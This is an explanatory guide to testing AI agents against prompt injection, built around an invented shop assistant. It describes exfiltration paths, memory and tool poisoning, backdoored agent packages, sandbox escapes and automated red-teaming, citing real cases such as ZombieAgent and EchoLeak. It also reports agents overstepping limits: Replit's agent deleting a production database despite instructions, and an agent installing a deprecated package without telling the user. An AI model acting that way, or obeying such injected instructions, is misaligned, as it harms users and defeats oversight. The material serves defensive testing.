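The table below shows what the invented assistant can read, do and send, assuming that the lookup and refund tools work on any order, the model writes the text of each reply, and the program always sends the reply to the address the message came from.

| Source | Who controls it | Reachable action | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an incoming email | Anyone who knows the support address | Look up any order, pay a refund, send a reply | The sender gets money he isn't owed, or another customer's address |
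| Attachments, such as a photo of a broken kettle | Anyone who knows the support address | The same | The same, from text that an employee may not notice in the picture |
| Earlier messages quoted in an email | The sender, who can edit them | Pay a refund | The shop honours a promise that its staff never made |
| Names and delivery notes in the order database | Any customer who places an order | Look up any order, pay a refund, send a reply | Hostile text gets past a filter that screens only email |
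| Returns page | Employees and contractors who can edit the website | Pay refunds under a false policy | Wrong refunds to many customers until somebody notices |
| Confirmation from the refund tool | The payment company | Pay the refund again | The shop pays twice after a false report of failure |

The assistant has all three properties under both rules. Labelling the whole order database "trusted" would be a mistake, because the shop controls the prices and dates in it but not the delivery notes. The problem in the last row could occur without an attacker, because an ordinary fault at the payment company could have the same effect.

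A fixed reply address prevents a stranger from having someone else's data sent to a third party, but the stranger can still ask the assistant to send him the data. To prevent this, the shop would have to limit which orders the assistant can look up for a given sender, or have someone check its replies.

### Exits that the map leaves out

Data may be able to leave by routes other than the reply, which a team that stopped at this table would probably miss. If the refund tool lets the model enter a reason for the payment, that reason may appear on the customer's bank statement. Employees may also review the assistant's conversations on a web page that loads images, which would recreate part of the EchoLeak path.

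Tools that seem only to read can also send data, which is easy to overlook. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an enterprise scenario in which an agent opened a web page with hidden instructions, looked up a company secret and sent it out in the address of its next web request. The agent used the same web tool to read the instructions and send the secret. With one try per wording, the share of attack wordings that succeeded ranged from 72 percent on one model to zero on several others. The models date from 2025, but the path doesn't depend on the model, which only determines how often an attacker can use it.

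Anthropic had anticipated this problem in its Claude chat product. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so an attacker couldn't make it put private data in an address. However, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in an attack published in July 2026. Paul set up a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links.

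Data can also leave without any tool call. Chang and colleagues describe an assistant, running in a command-line window on a Mac, that read a spreadsheet with hostile text in one cell. The model only produced text, which contained control characters and data from other rows. The window interpreted those characters and sent a DNS request, the kind of query a computer makes to find a website, with the data inside. In another case, the coding agent Devin started a web server that exposed its files and then opened that server to the internet, so an attacker could download the files.

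If an agent can hand work to another agent, the map should also include the second agent's tools. In PromptArmor's attack on Google's Antigravity programming tool, which Willison covers in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the main agent collected credentials and code, and a helper agent used its browser to send them to a malicious site.

A product's output can also become its input. Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the document it was drafting. Anyone who later used that draft as source material would pass the instructions on, even without the original document. A map that listed "our own documents" as trusted would miss this route. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but that no mitigation yet covers the whole class of attack.

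A practical way to find such paths is to trace every piece of text the model can write, including the parameters of its tool calls, through the programs and people that will handle it. In EchoLeak, the trace would lead from the answer to the browser, then to Teams and then to the open internet. For the calendar flaw, it would lead from the event's description to everyone who can view the calendar.

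The tracing has to start again whenever someone connects a new tool. Willison notes that vendors promptly blocked almost all the data-theft attacks he had collected by June 2025, usually by closing the path the data left through. But a vendor can't close a path that a customer creates by combining tools from different suppliers.

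## Checking memory, tools and the surrounding software

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini worked through text the assistant read and acted on while answering a single request. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, load tools that strangers wrote, pass the model's output to other programs or take instructions from other agents. A tester who only sends hostile emails to the fictional shop's assistant and reads the replies could miss a weakness in any of these features.

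OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first six descriptions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, and the other four follow the announcement by OWASP (2025).

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do |
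| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of vague prompts, excessive access or poisoned input |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plugin or agent changes behaviour or exposes data |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code without isolation or review |
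| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile entries in memory or reference documents affect later work |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and grows |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
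| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own |

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises a report OWASP has since published on the state of agent security. The 2025 edition listed plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition cites CVEs (public identifiers for specific software vulnerabilities), vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. The categories overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to count incidents. For example, if a hostile email led the invented assistant to save a false note, and the note led it to pay a refund a month later, the attack could fit ASI01, ASI02 or ASI06.

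### Memory that outlasts the attack

Suppose the shop lets its assistant keep notes on each customer so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. A stranger's email could lead the model to save a false note, such as that the shop has agreed to refund him without a return. Even if an employee deleted the email the same day, the program would still put the note in the context window whenever the stranger wrote again. By then, the note would look like the shop's own record. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a website saves a visitor's hostile code and serves it to later visitors.

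A product can have this weakness without a feature called "memory". *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) lists document stores, workspace files, databases and the data held by connected tools among the places where text can survive a session. The program loads some of this text every time and some only when a search or tool call retrieves it, as with the delivery notes in the invented shop's order database.

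Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step of such an attack on six models. They created 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory that an attacker might want stored. They used the same hostile wording to insert every false memory, having found it by letting one model propose wordings while another criticised the failures. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false memories meant to change its answers or its picture of the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 percent. When a separate program monitored the conversation and saved the notes, the figures fell to 75.0 and 13.6 percent.

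A stored memory has no effect until the software retrieves it. The researchers mixed the false memories with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. The software retrieved the false memory at least 90 percent of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3 to 18 percent of the time when the request was unrelated.

According to the paper's abstract, poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, but this range covers only related requests for which the software had already retrieved the memory. Over the whole chain, from the document to the later conversation, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of cases when the goal was to change the assistant's answers and in 3.0 to 66.0 percent when the goal was an action. The 3.0 percent result is probably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only 6.5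 percent of the memories aimed at actions. Another model judged the outcomes, and the actions took place in a simulated environment.

Studies disagree about how hard it is to plant a memory. Gadgil and colleagues first tried to use outside content to make two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, overwrite their memory files. They found this difficult, and ran their main experiment on files that already contained the hostile instruction. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a single email planted a memory that went unmentioned in the reply to the user and changed later behaviour in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4 percent on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

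Much of the difference probably comes from how carefully the attacks were worded. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a simpler method, putting the false memory in a fake user review, and GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2 percent of these memories. The target may matter too, since Gadgil and colleagues suspect that agents treat their files of standing instructions as more privileged than other text. Finding nothing in memory after trying a few obvious wordings is therefore only weak evidence that an agent resists this kind of attack.

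### What happens once the instruction is there

Gadgil and colleagues built a fictional software engineer's workspace and planted one of three instructions in it. The first told the agent to add code that exposes a private login key, the second to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and the third to recommend a particular credit card. They gave each of four models an ordinary task ten times per instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-exposing code in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. But Opus installed the outdated package nine times and GPT-5.5 eight times. GPT-5.5 also recommended the card in all ten trials, while Opus never did.

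The stronger models resisted the obviously malicious instruction and mostly followed the one that looked like normal project setup. Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Each instruction was also in a different file, so the rates don't show which goal is easiest to achieve.

The experiment also tracked the instructions across later sessions. Opus refused to expose the key in every session, yet the instruction was still in the file at the end of every sequence. When it noticed the credit card rule, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the lines, but left the file alone. That is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't rewrite its owner's files without permission, but a weaker model could open the same workspace the next day and follow the instruction. GPT-5.2 rarely installed the package, but in one case it copied the instruction to install it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

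*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates a lasting attack on ChatGPT. When a user shares a hostile file, the model saves two rules to its memory. The first is to open a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The attacker can then change the instructions by sending a new email.

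OpenAI had partly guarded against this by preventing a chat from using memory after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but Radware found that a chat could read memory first and then use Gmail. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. This account comes from Radware itself and describes a demonstration. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that it is mainly researchers who have shown memory poisoning so far.

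### A test in two sessions

Tests that begin and end within one session can't find this weakness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two widely used sets of injection tests, on these grounds, and separately measures whether a memory is saved and whether it is later used. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) used 155 multi-session task sequences and found all five memory systems they tested susceptible, though the effects varied a good deal.

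For the invented assistant, the tester would first send a hostile email through the normal support address and check what the assistant saved, whatever its reply said. Next, she would restart it with a fresh context window and send an ordinary message from the same customer on the same subject as the planted note. If the note is about refunds and she asks about opening hours, the assistant may pass the test only because it never retrieved the note. She should also send a message from a different customer to check whether notes leak between customers' files. Finally, she would delete the note and check that no copy remains in a summary or an index.

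If the test fails, the shop can restrict what the program saves. Kasabji recommends recording where each memory came from and when, and making memories from doubtful sources expire. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes screening each memory before the program stores it, based on its origin, the authority of its source and the functions it could affect. Under such a rule, a stranger's email could add a note about his broken kettle but not about the refund policy.

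Checking the origin can still miss an attack, however. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a social media post truthfully states the preferences of the poster's own user. The victim's agent reads the post and stores those preferences as the victim's. Because the post is true and the agent correctly identifies who wrote it, neither a content filter nor a record of origin detects the attack. The invented assistant could make the same mistake without an attacker if a customer mentioned that her sister prefers store credit.

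Telling the model to be careful works less reliably. Pulipaka and colleagues added a plain warning against saving memories from outside documents, and GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6 percent of the false memories about behaviour. A warning refined by automated search reduced the rate on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent when the attack could adapt to that warning. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the refined warning kept the rate at zero even against the adapted attack. Because the results vary so much between models, a shop has to test the defence with the model it uses.

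### Tools and skills from strangers

The context window includes a description of every tool, so whoever writes a description can use it to give the model instructions. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. If the invented shop added a parcel-tracking tool from a public directory, a hostile description could lead the model to put the customer's full order record in every tracking request, even if the tool's code contained nothing malicious. A skill is even more exposed because it consists mostly of instructions to the model.

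The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including ordinary packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22 percent of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent ran code during installation or loading. Of the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 44 percent contained instructions to send data out, but none ran code during installation or loading. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would find little in those skills.

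These are percentages of the flagged components, and the article doesn't say how many were flagged, so a shop can't use them to estimate how likely it is to pick a bad tool. Ox also sells security products. Other figures come from ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 manually confirmed malicious skills there, and Straiker, another vendor, classes about 5 percent of the skills it analysed as malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Neither figure shows how many people installed these skills.

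Checking a tool once, when the shop adopts it, is not enough. The publisher of an MCP server called postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before adding one line that sent data out. But Ox found that 82 percent of cases were malicious in the first version observed, so an old version often can't serve as a clean reference.

### Packages beneath the agent

An attacker can also reach an agent through the ordinary software it runs on. LiteLLM is a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to models. In March 2026 an attacker used a compromised setup of Trivy, a security scanner, to obtain the token for publishing LiteLLM, then uploaded two versions with a backdoor to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They stayed there for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security, which cites OWASP's report. Automated systems account for many downloads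 of popular packages, so the number of affected companies is probably much lower.

A similar attack hit Microsoft's official agent-framework package in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two releases that searched developers' machines for passwords and access tokens. The hostile code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. The framework still worked as usual, so a team's tests of whether its agent answered customers correctly would all have passed. Three security companies caught the releases and PyPI quarantined them, but the attacker uploaded the second after PyPI had quarantined the first.

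The usual precaution is to pin a package, which means naming the exact version to install, but this often does less than people expect. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined an MCP server that his company had pinned to one release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks, because the launcher fixed only the server's own version and fetched the other packages afresh. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption.

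Corelight then installed five servers from lock files, which list the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents. The packages did not change over two weeks and 457 starts. But frozen software stops receiving security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if necessary.

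The invented shop could check its tools in much the same way. It would save a copy of every tool description and skill, have someone read the text with invisible characters displayed, and stop the assistant from starting if a description or package changes without approval. A tester could then add a dummy tool whose description contains a harmless but unmistakable instruction, such as to include a particular word in every reply, and see whether the model follows it. Ox found that 67 percent ran on computers the publisher controls. Customers can't inspect the code of these tools and can only watch what they request and return.

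### When model output reaches a command line

Coding agents routinely run commands. The hypothetical assistant might too, if a developer gave it a tool that shrinks customers' photos by running an image program. If the surrounding software builds the command by pasting in a file name that the model supplies, anyone who can influence that name may be able to add a second command. This is the same kind of flaw as SQL injection, and here the established fix of passing the value separately from the command works.

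Help Net Security's summary of the OWASP report describes CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor let certain harmless commands run without asking the user, including "git branch", which developers use to manage versions of a project. An attacker who could tamper with the environment in which these commands ran could make one of them do something else. Cursor would still approve it automatically because the command's name was on the list of permitted commands.

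Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The vulnerability CVE-2025-59532 let the agent's own output change the sandbox's boundary, so the sandbox gave little protection against an attacker who could steer the model.

In DockerDash, the hostile text was in the description attached to a Docker image, a packaged piece of software. When a developer asked Docker's assistant, Gordon, about the image, Gordon read the description and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026) takes the case from a paper by the vendor Noma Security.

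Testers can check for all of these without persuading a model to do anything. They can replace the model with a small program that produces the worst output they can think of, such as file names with extra commands attached, paths outside the permitted folder, or requests to change the sandbox's settings. They should also run every command on the permitted list after tampering with the settings that command reads. The surrounding software should refuse or contain all of it. Unlike tests with a live model, these should give the same result every time, so developers can rerun them after each code change. They don't measure how often a real model would write such output, but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

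### Rules that exist only in the prompt

A developer might rely on an instruction telling the invented assistant never to discuss one customer's order with another. But if the lookup tool returns any order to anyone, orders stay private only if the model follows that instruction. Such a tool lacks what security engineers call authorisation, a check that a particular person is allowed to do a particular thing.

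In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database with more than 1,200 records on executives, even though a user had told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved. The model received the instruction as text, but the agent's credentials evidently still allowed the deletion. OWASP's report notes that an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions.

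This is one of the easiest weaknesses to test. The tester creates two customers, A and B, calls the lookup tool directly on behalf of A, and asks for B's order. If she gets it, the product fails, even if the model refuses the same request in conversation. She should also check how the tool identifies the customer. If the model fills in the customer's name as a parameter, a hostile email can change it, so the surrounding program has to supply the identity. For an email assistant, the program would also need proof of who wrote the message, because senders can forge their addresses.

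Even a correct permission check doesn't stop one kind of attack. In ForcedLeak, which Noma also describes, an outsider put instructions into a contact form on a company's website. The form created a record in the company's Salesforce system. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive data and sent it to the attacker. The employee may well have been allowed to see that data, in which case a check on her permissions would have let the request through, even though it came from the attacker's instructions.

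### Messages from other agents

The shop might later add a second agent that only pays refunds. The support assistant would read the emails and send this agent short requests with the order number, the amount and the reason. An attacker could still reach the refund agent through the support assistant, even though the refund agent never sees a stranger's email. If the support assistant follows a hostile email, it passes on the attacker's request in its own words. The refund agent then has less evidence of the attack than the support assistant had, because it can't see the original email.

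OWASP's category for communication between agents focuses on forged messages, which developers can counter by signing each message so the recipient can verify the sender. A signature doesn't help when the real support assistant sends a bad request. The refund agent, or preferably the ordinary software around it, has to check the order and the amount against the shop's records instead of trusting the message.

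Documented attacks of this kind are hard to find. Straiker reports that malicious skills on ClawHub spread through Moltbook, a social network for agents, where agents promoted them to one another, and that the skills then emptied cryptocurrency wallets. The vendor's account is short and doesn't establish how many agents installed a skill because another agent had recommended it. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity is a clearer example, but it was only a demonstration. In it, a helper agent sent out the data that the main agent had collected.

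For the invented pair of agents, a tester would send the refund agent two kinds of message. The first would come from a false sender, and the refund agent should reject it. The second would come through the support assistant's real account and request a refund on an order that doesn't qualify, claiming that a manager has approved it. If the refund agent pays, it is relying on the support assistant's judgement, and splitting the work has added no protection. The tester should then try the full route, starting with a customer's email, because the support assistant may drop or soften the hostile part when it summarises the email.

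### What ordinary security testing already finds

Companies that sell software usually do some security testing, such as scans for vulnerable packages and occasional penetration tests. This covers part of the testing needed for an AI product that acts on its own.

| Weakness | What ordinary testing can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Outsiders who can write to the memory store directly | A false note that the model saves itself and acts on weeks later |
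| Poisoned tools and skills | Packages with published vulnerabilities | Hostile instructions in plain English |
| Model output in commands | Unsafe handling of file names and other parameters | Text in an email or file that leads the model to write the command |
| Missing authorisation | One customer's access to another's records | A request that a stranger caused but an entitled employee made |
| Trust between agents | Messages from forged senders | A genuine message that passes on an attacker's wishes |

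Testers will find the problems in the middle column only if they treat the model as an outside source of input. A developer may carefully check everything a customer types into a form but trust the parameters of a tool call because they come from the company's own software.

Package scanners can also miss software that agents install themselves. Glow Labs, a security research group, studied sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98 percent of these sessions the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. Because Glow studied only these sessions, the figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers. One of the servers, which lets an agent control a web browser, had a flaw that allowed a prompt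 injection to start any program on the developer's machine. Glow reported the flaw, but the maintainers had archived the project in May 2025 and will not fix it there.

The company's usual tools would probably not have raised an alarm. A package scanner checks the project's list of dependencies, where these servers never appear, and the flaws have no CVE numbers for it to match. Monitoring software on the developer's machine records a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. Telling the agent to look a package up first doesn't solve the problem. In one session the agent did so, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package without telling the user.

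Noma draws a related distinction between tools and skills. A company can log each call to an MCP server, with its parameters and the response, and compare them with what it expected, but for a skill it can log only that the program loaded the text. If the agent later deletes a file, investigators can see the deletion but can only guess which instruction led to it.

Frequent updates make all of this harder. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, seven release updates at least daily. The fastest averaged one every eight hours, so a buyer's scan report may be out of date within a day.

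## Running the attack tests

After the invented shop has mapped its assistant and checked the surrounding software, it needs red teaming to find out how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. The testers should use a copy of the assistant with fake customers and money, because a successful attack will trigger a refund.

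### Turning the map into scenarios

The testers begin by turning rows of the map into scenarios. Each scenario needs an ordinary task, a place for the hostile text, a harmful action that the attacker wants, and a way to tell whether the action happened. The shop might start with these four:

| Ordinary task | Place for the hostile text | Harmful action | Proof that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
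| Refund a kettle with a cracked lid | The customer's email | Refund an order that doesn't qualify | A payment in the dummy accounts |
| Say when a parcel will arrive | Delivery notes in the order database | Reveal another customer's address | The address in an outgoing reply |
| Assess a photo of a broken mug | Writing inside the photo | Refund more than the mug cost | The amount in the dummy accounts |
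| Answer a follow-up email | An earlier message quoted in the email | Honour a promise that staff never made | A payment with no matching approval |

The harmful action in a test should look like part of the assistant's job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks for urgent emails. The attacker wants it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. A model that rejects an absurd order may still follow one like this, so if the shop tested only absurd orders, it would probably overrate its assistant's security.

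### What the attacker knows and how often he may try

Before the first attack, the testers decide how much their attacker may know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker can inspect the model's internals, see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only the finished output. A thief who emails the shop has the least access, since he sees only the reply.

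Nasr and colleagues still recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Security engineers have long made this assumption, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Against one defence, their attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of it and 95 percent with full knowledge of its design. Such tests, however, overstate the danger from a casual fraudster. The shop could run tests with and without these assumptions and report the results separately.

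An adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and changes the attack accordingly. Machine-learning papers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who only knows how the defence works, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which kind of attacker it tested against.

The testers also set the number of tries in advance and keep it the same for every version of the product. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker gets 200 tries per scenario against coding agents but only ten against browser agents. The two sets of results aren't comparable, because every extra try gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

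### Counting actions

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. For the invented assistant, that goal should be to change the shop's records or send a message containing someone else's data. The wording of the assistant's reply is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded, because the assistant could pay a false refund without mentioning it or announce a refund it never paid.

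Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent's tool calls matched the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the final reply, mainly for whether it hid the attack from the user. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable because the right text can fool them too, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. At the invented shop, a program could check the payments and addresses, and a person would only have to read a sample of the replies.

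### Fixed attacks and the perfect score

The easiest attacks to run come ready-made, with scoring, in published benchmarks such as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel-booking service, the chat program Slack, and office software with email and a calendar. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server.

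The software puts the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email, and runs the agent. Fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent out the calendar and whether it completed the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids the unreliability of language-model judges. The original AgentDojo had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, and researchers have since used a version with 949.

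Because the attacks never change, developers can rerun them after every update and compare the results. An agent that fails has a real weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a deliberately simple defence, in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo, with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 57.7 percent of the time without this filter and never with it.

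They then attacked the same filter in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tests. The benchmark's own attacks failed again. Seven harder templates brought the success rate to 12.5 percent. Finally, a language model given information about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds, which raised the total to 30 percent. The total for PromptArmor, a rival filter with a published rate of 0.47 percent on AgentDojo, was 75.5 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues still recommend their filter as a baseline, and it clearly did better than PromptArmor. But if they had run only the benchmark's own attacks, they could truthfully have reported a perfect score for a filter that stronger attacks beat in almost a third of these tests.

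Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic says Claude models have reached the ceiling on most public ones, so it has replaced its main benchmark, an older collection of attacks, with 1,130 newer attacks in 28 scenarios.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, from extra instructions in the prompt to separate filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of them. It rose from as low as 1 percent to more than 95 percent for two defences that rely on the prompt, and from 2 to 96 percent for a model trained to resist injection. The most resistant of the four filters let through 71 percent of attacks.

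Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaking. The researchers tested each defence with the attack they expected to work best against it, and set no tight limit on computing power. The figures therefore show that attackers can beat these defences, but can't be used to rank the defences or estimate how much computing power an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, even if every attack in it fails.

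### Automated attackers

Testers can automate much of this work. One method is search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack and keeps the most promising versions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work.

He and colleagues describe a common version of the second method. The attacking model writes a group of candidate attacks for the same goal, and the test software runs each one against the agent and scores it 1 for success or 0 for failure. The software then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attacks succeed, those two get about 1.7 each and the other six get about −0.6 each. Training makes the model more likely to produce text with positive scores and less likely to produce text with negative ones. After many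 rounds, the model can write attacks for tasks it hasn't practised on.

OpenAI's December 2025 post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* describes an attacker of this type. The attacker targets the agent mode of the Atlas browser, in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it continually trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently work.

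eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which an attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter. A single demonstration can't establish how often this would happen. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

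Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the coding tests, when both models could reason before acting, Shade hijacked Claude Sonnet 5 at least once in 7 of 40 scenarios, compared with 23 for the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Shade had practised these scenarios on earlier models but not on Sonnet 5, so the low figure may partly reflect attacks that were poorly suited to the new model.

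### When more attacks train a weaker defence

Developers often retrain an agent on the attacks that their automated attacker has found, but He and colleagues found a case where a larger collection of attacks did not produce a stronger agent. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39 percent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

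The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 47.5 percent of the tests under the most successful attack. The other copy failed at most 27.5 percent under any attack.

With only 40 test tasks, that is 19 failures against 11. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* adds that the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks had already worked. They also tried a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and method, but outside the main comparison the gaps were only one and two tasks. In the fourth, it did better by one task. The finding therefore depends mostly on a single comparison and needs repeating on a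 larger scale.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools find a trick that works and then repeat it in new words, because a repeated trick earns the same reward as a new one. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, they found that both tools added few new techniques after the early part of training. A language model did the grading for this analysis, and nobody has checked its grades against human judgement.

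Other evidence suggests that a broad search can miss weaknesses. *AutoPI* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with an adaptive attacker that had 150 attempts per scenario. The model resisted the attacker in 60 percent of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36 percent when it had to focus on one particular technique. *AutoPI* recommends reporting the range of techniques next to the success rate. If a vendor tells the shop that its agent has survived thousands of attacks, the shop should ask how many techniques those attacks used.

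### Human attackers and the Gray Swan competition

People remain better than software at finding some weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who between them beat every defence in every scenario. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the participants collectively 100 percent. Hundreds of people had a large advantage over one program, so the result doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program.

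Dziemian and colleagues report on a large public competition on indirect injection, which Gray Swan ran over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool and help from AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). Participants saw the models only under random names. In each scenario, the agent was doing an ordinary task, and the participant could write text in one place, such as an email or a web page. To win, participants usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the reply.

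The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of these rates. Participants successfully attacked Gemini at least once in all 37 of the other scenarios, and Opus in 13 of them. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

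Agents that call tools, like the invented assistant, did worst, at 4.8 percent compared with 2.5 percent for coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding sessions, which may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between safety and scores on a hard science test was weak and could easily have arisen by chance.

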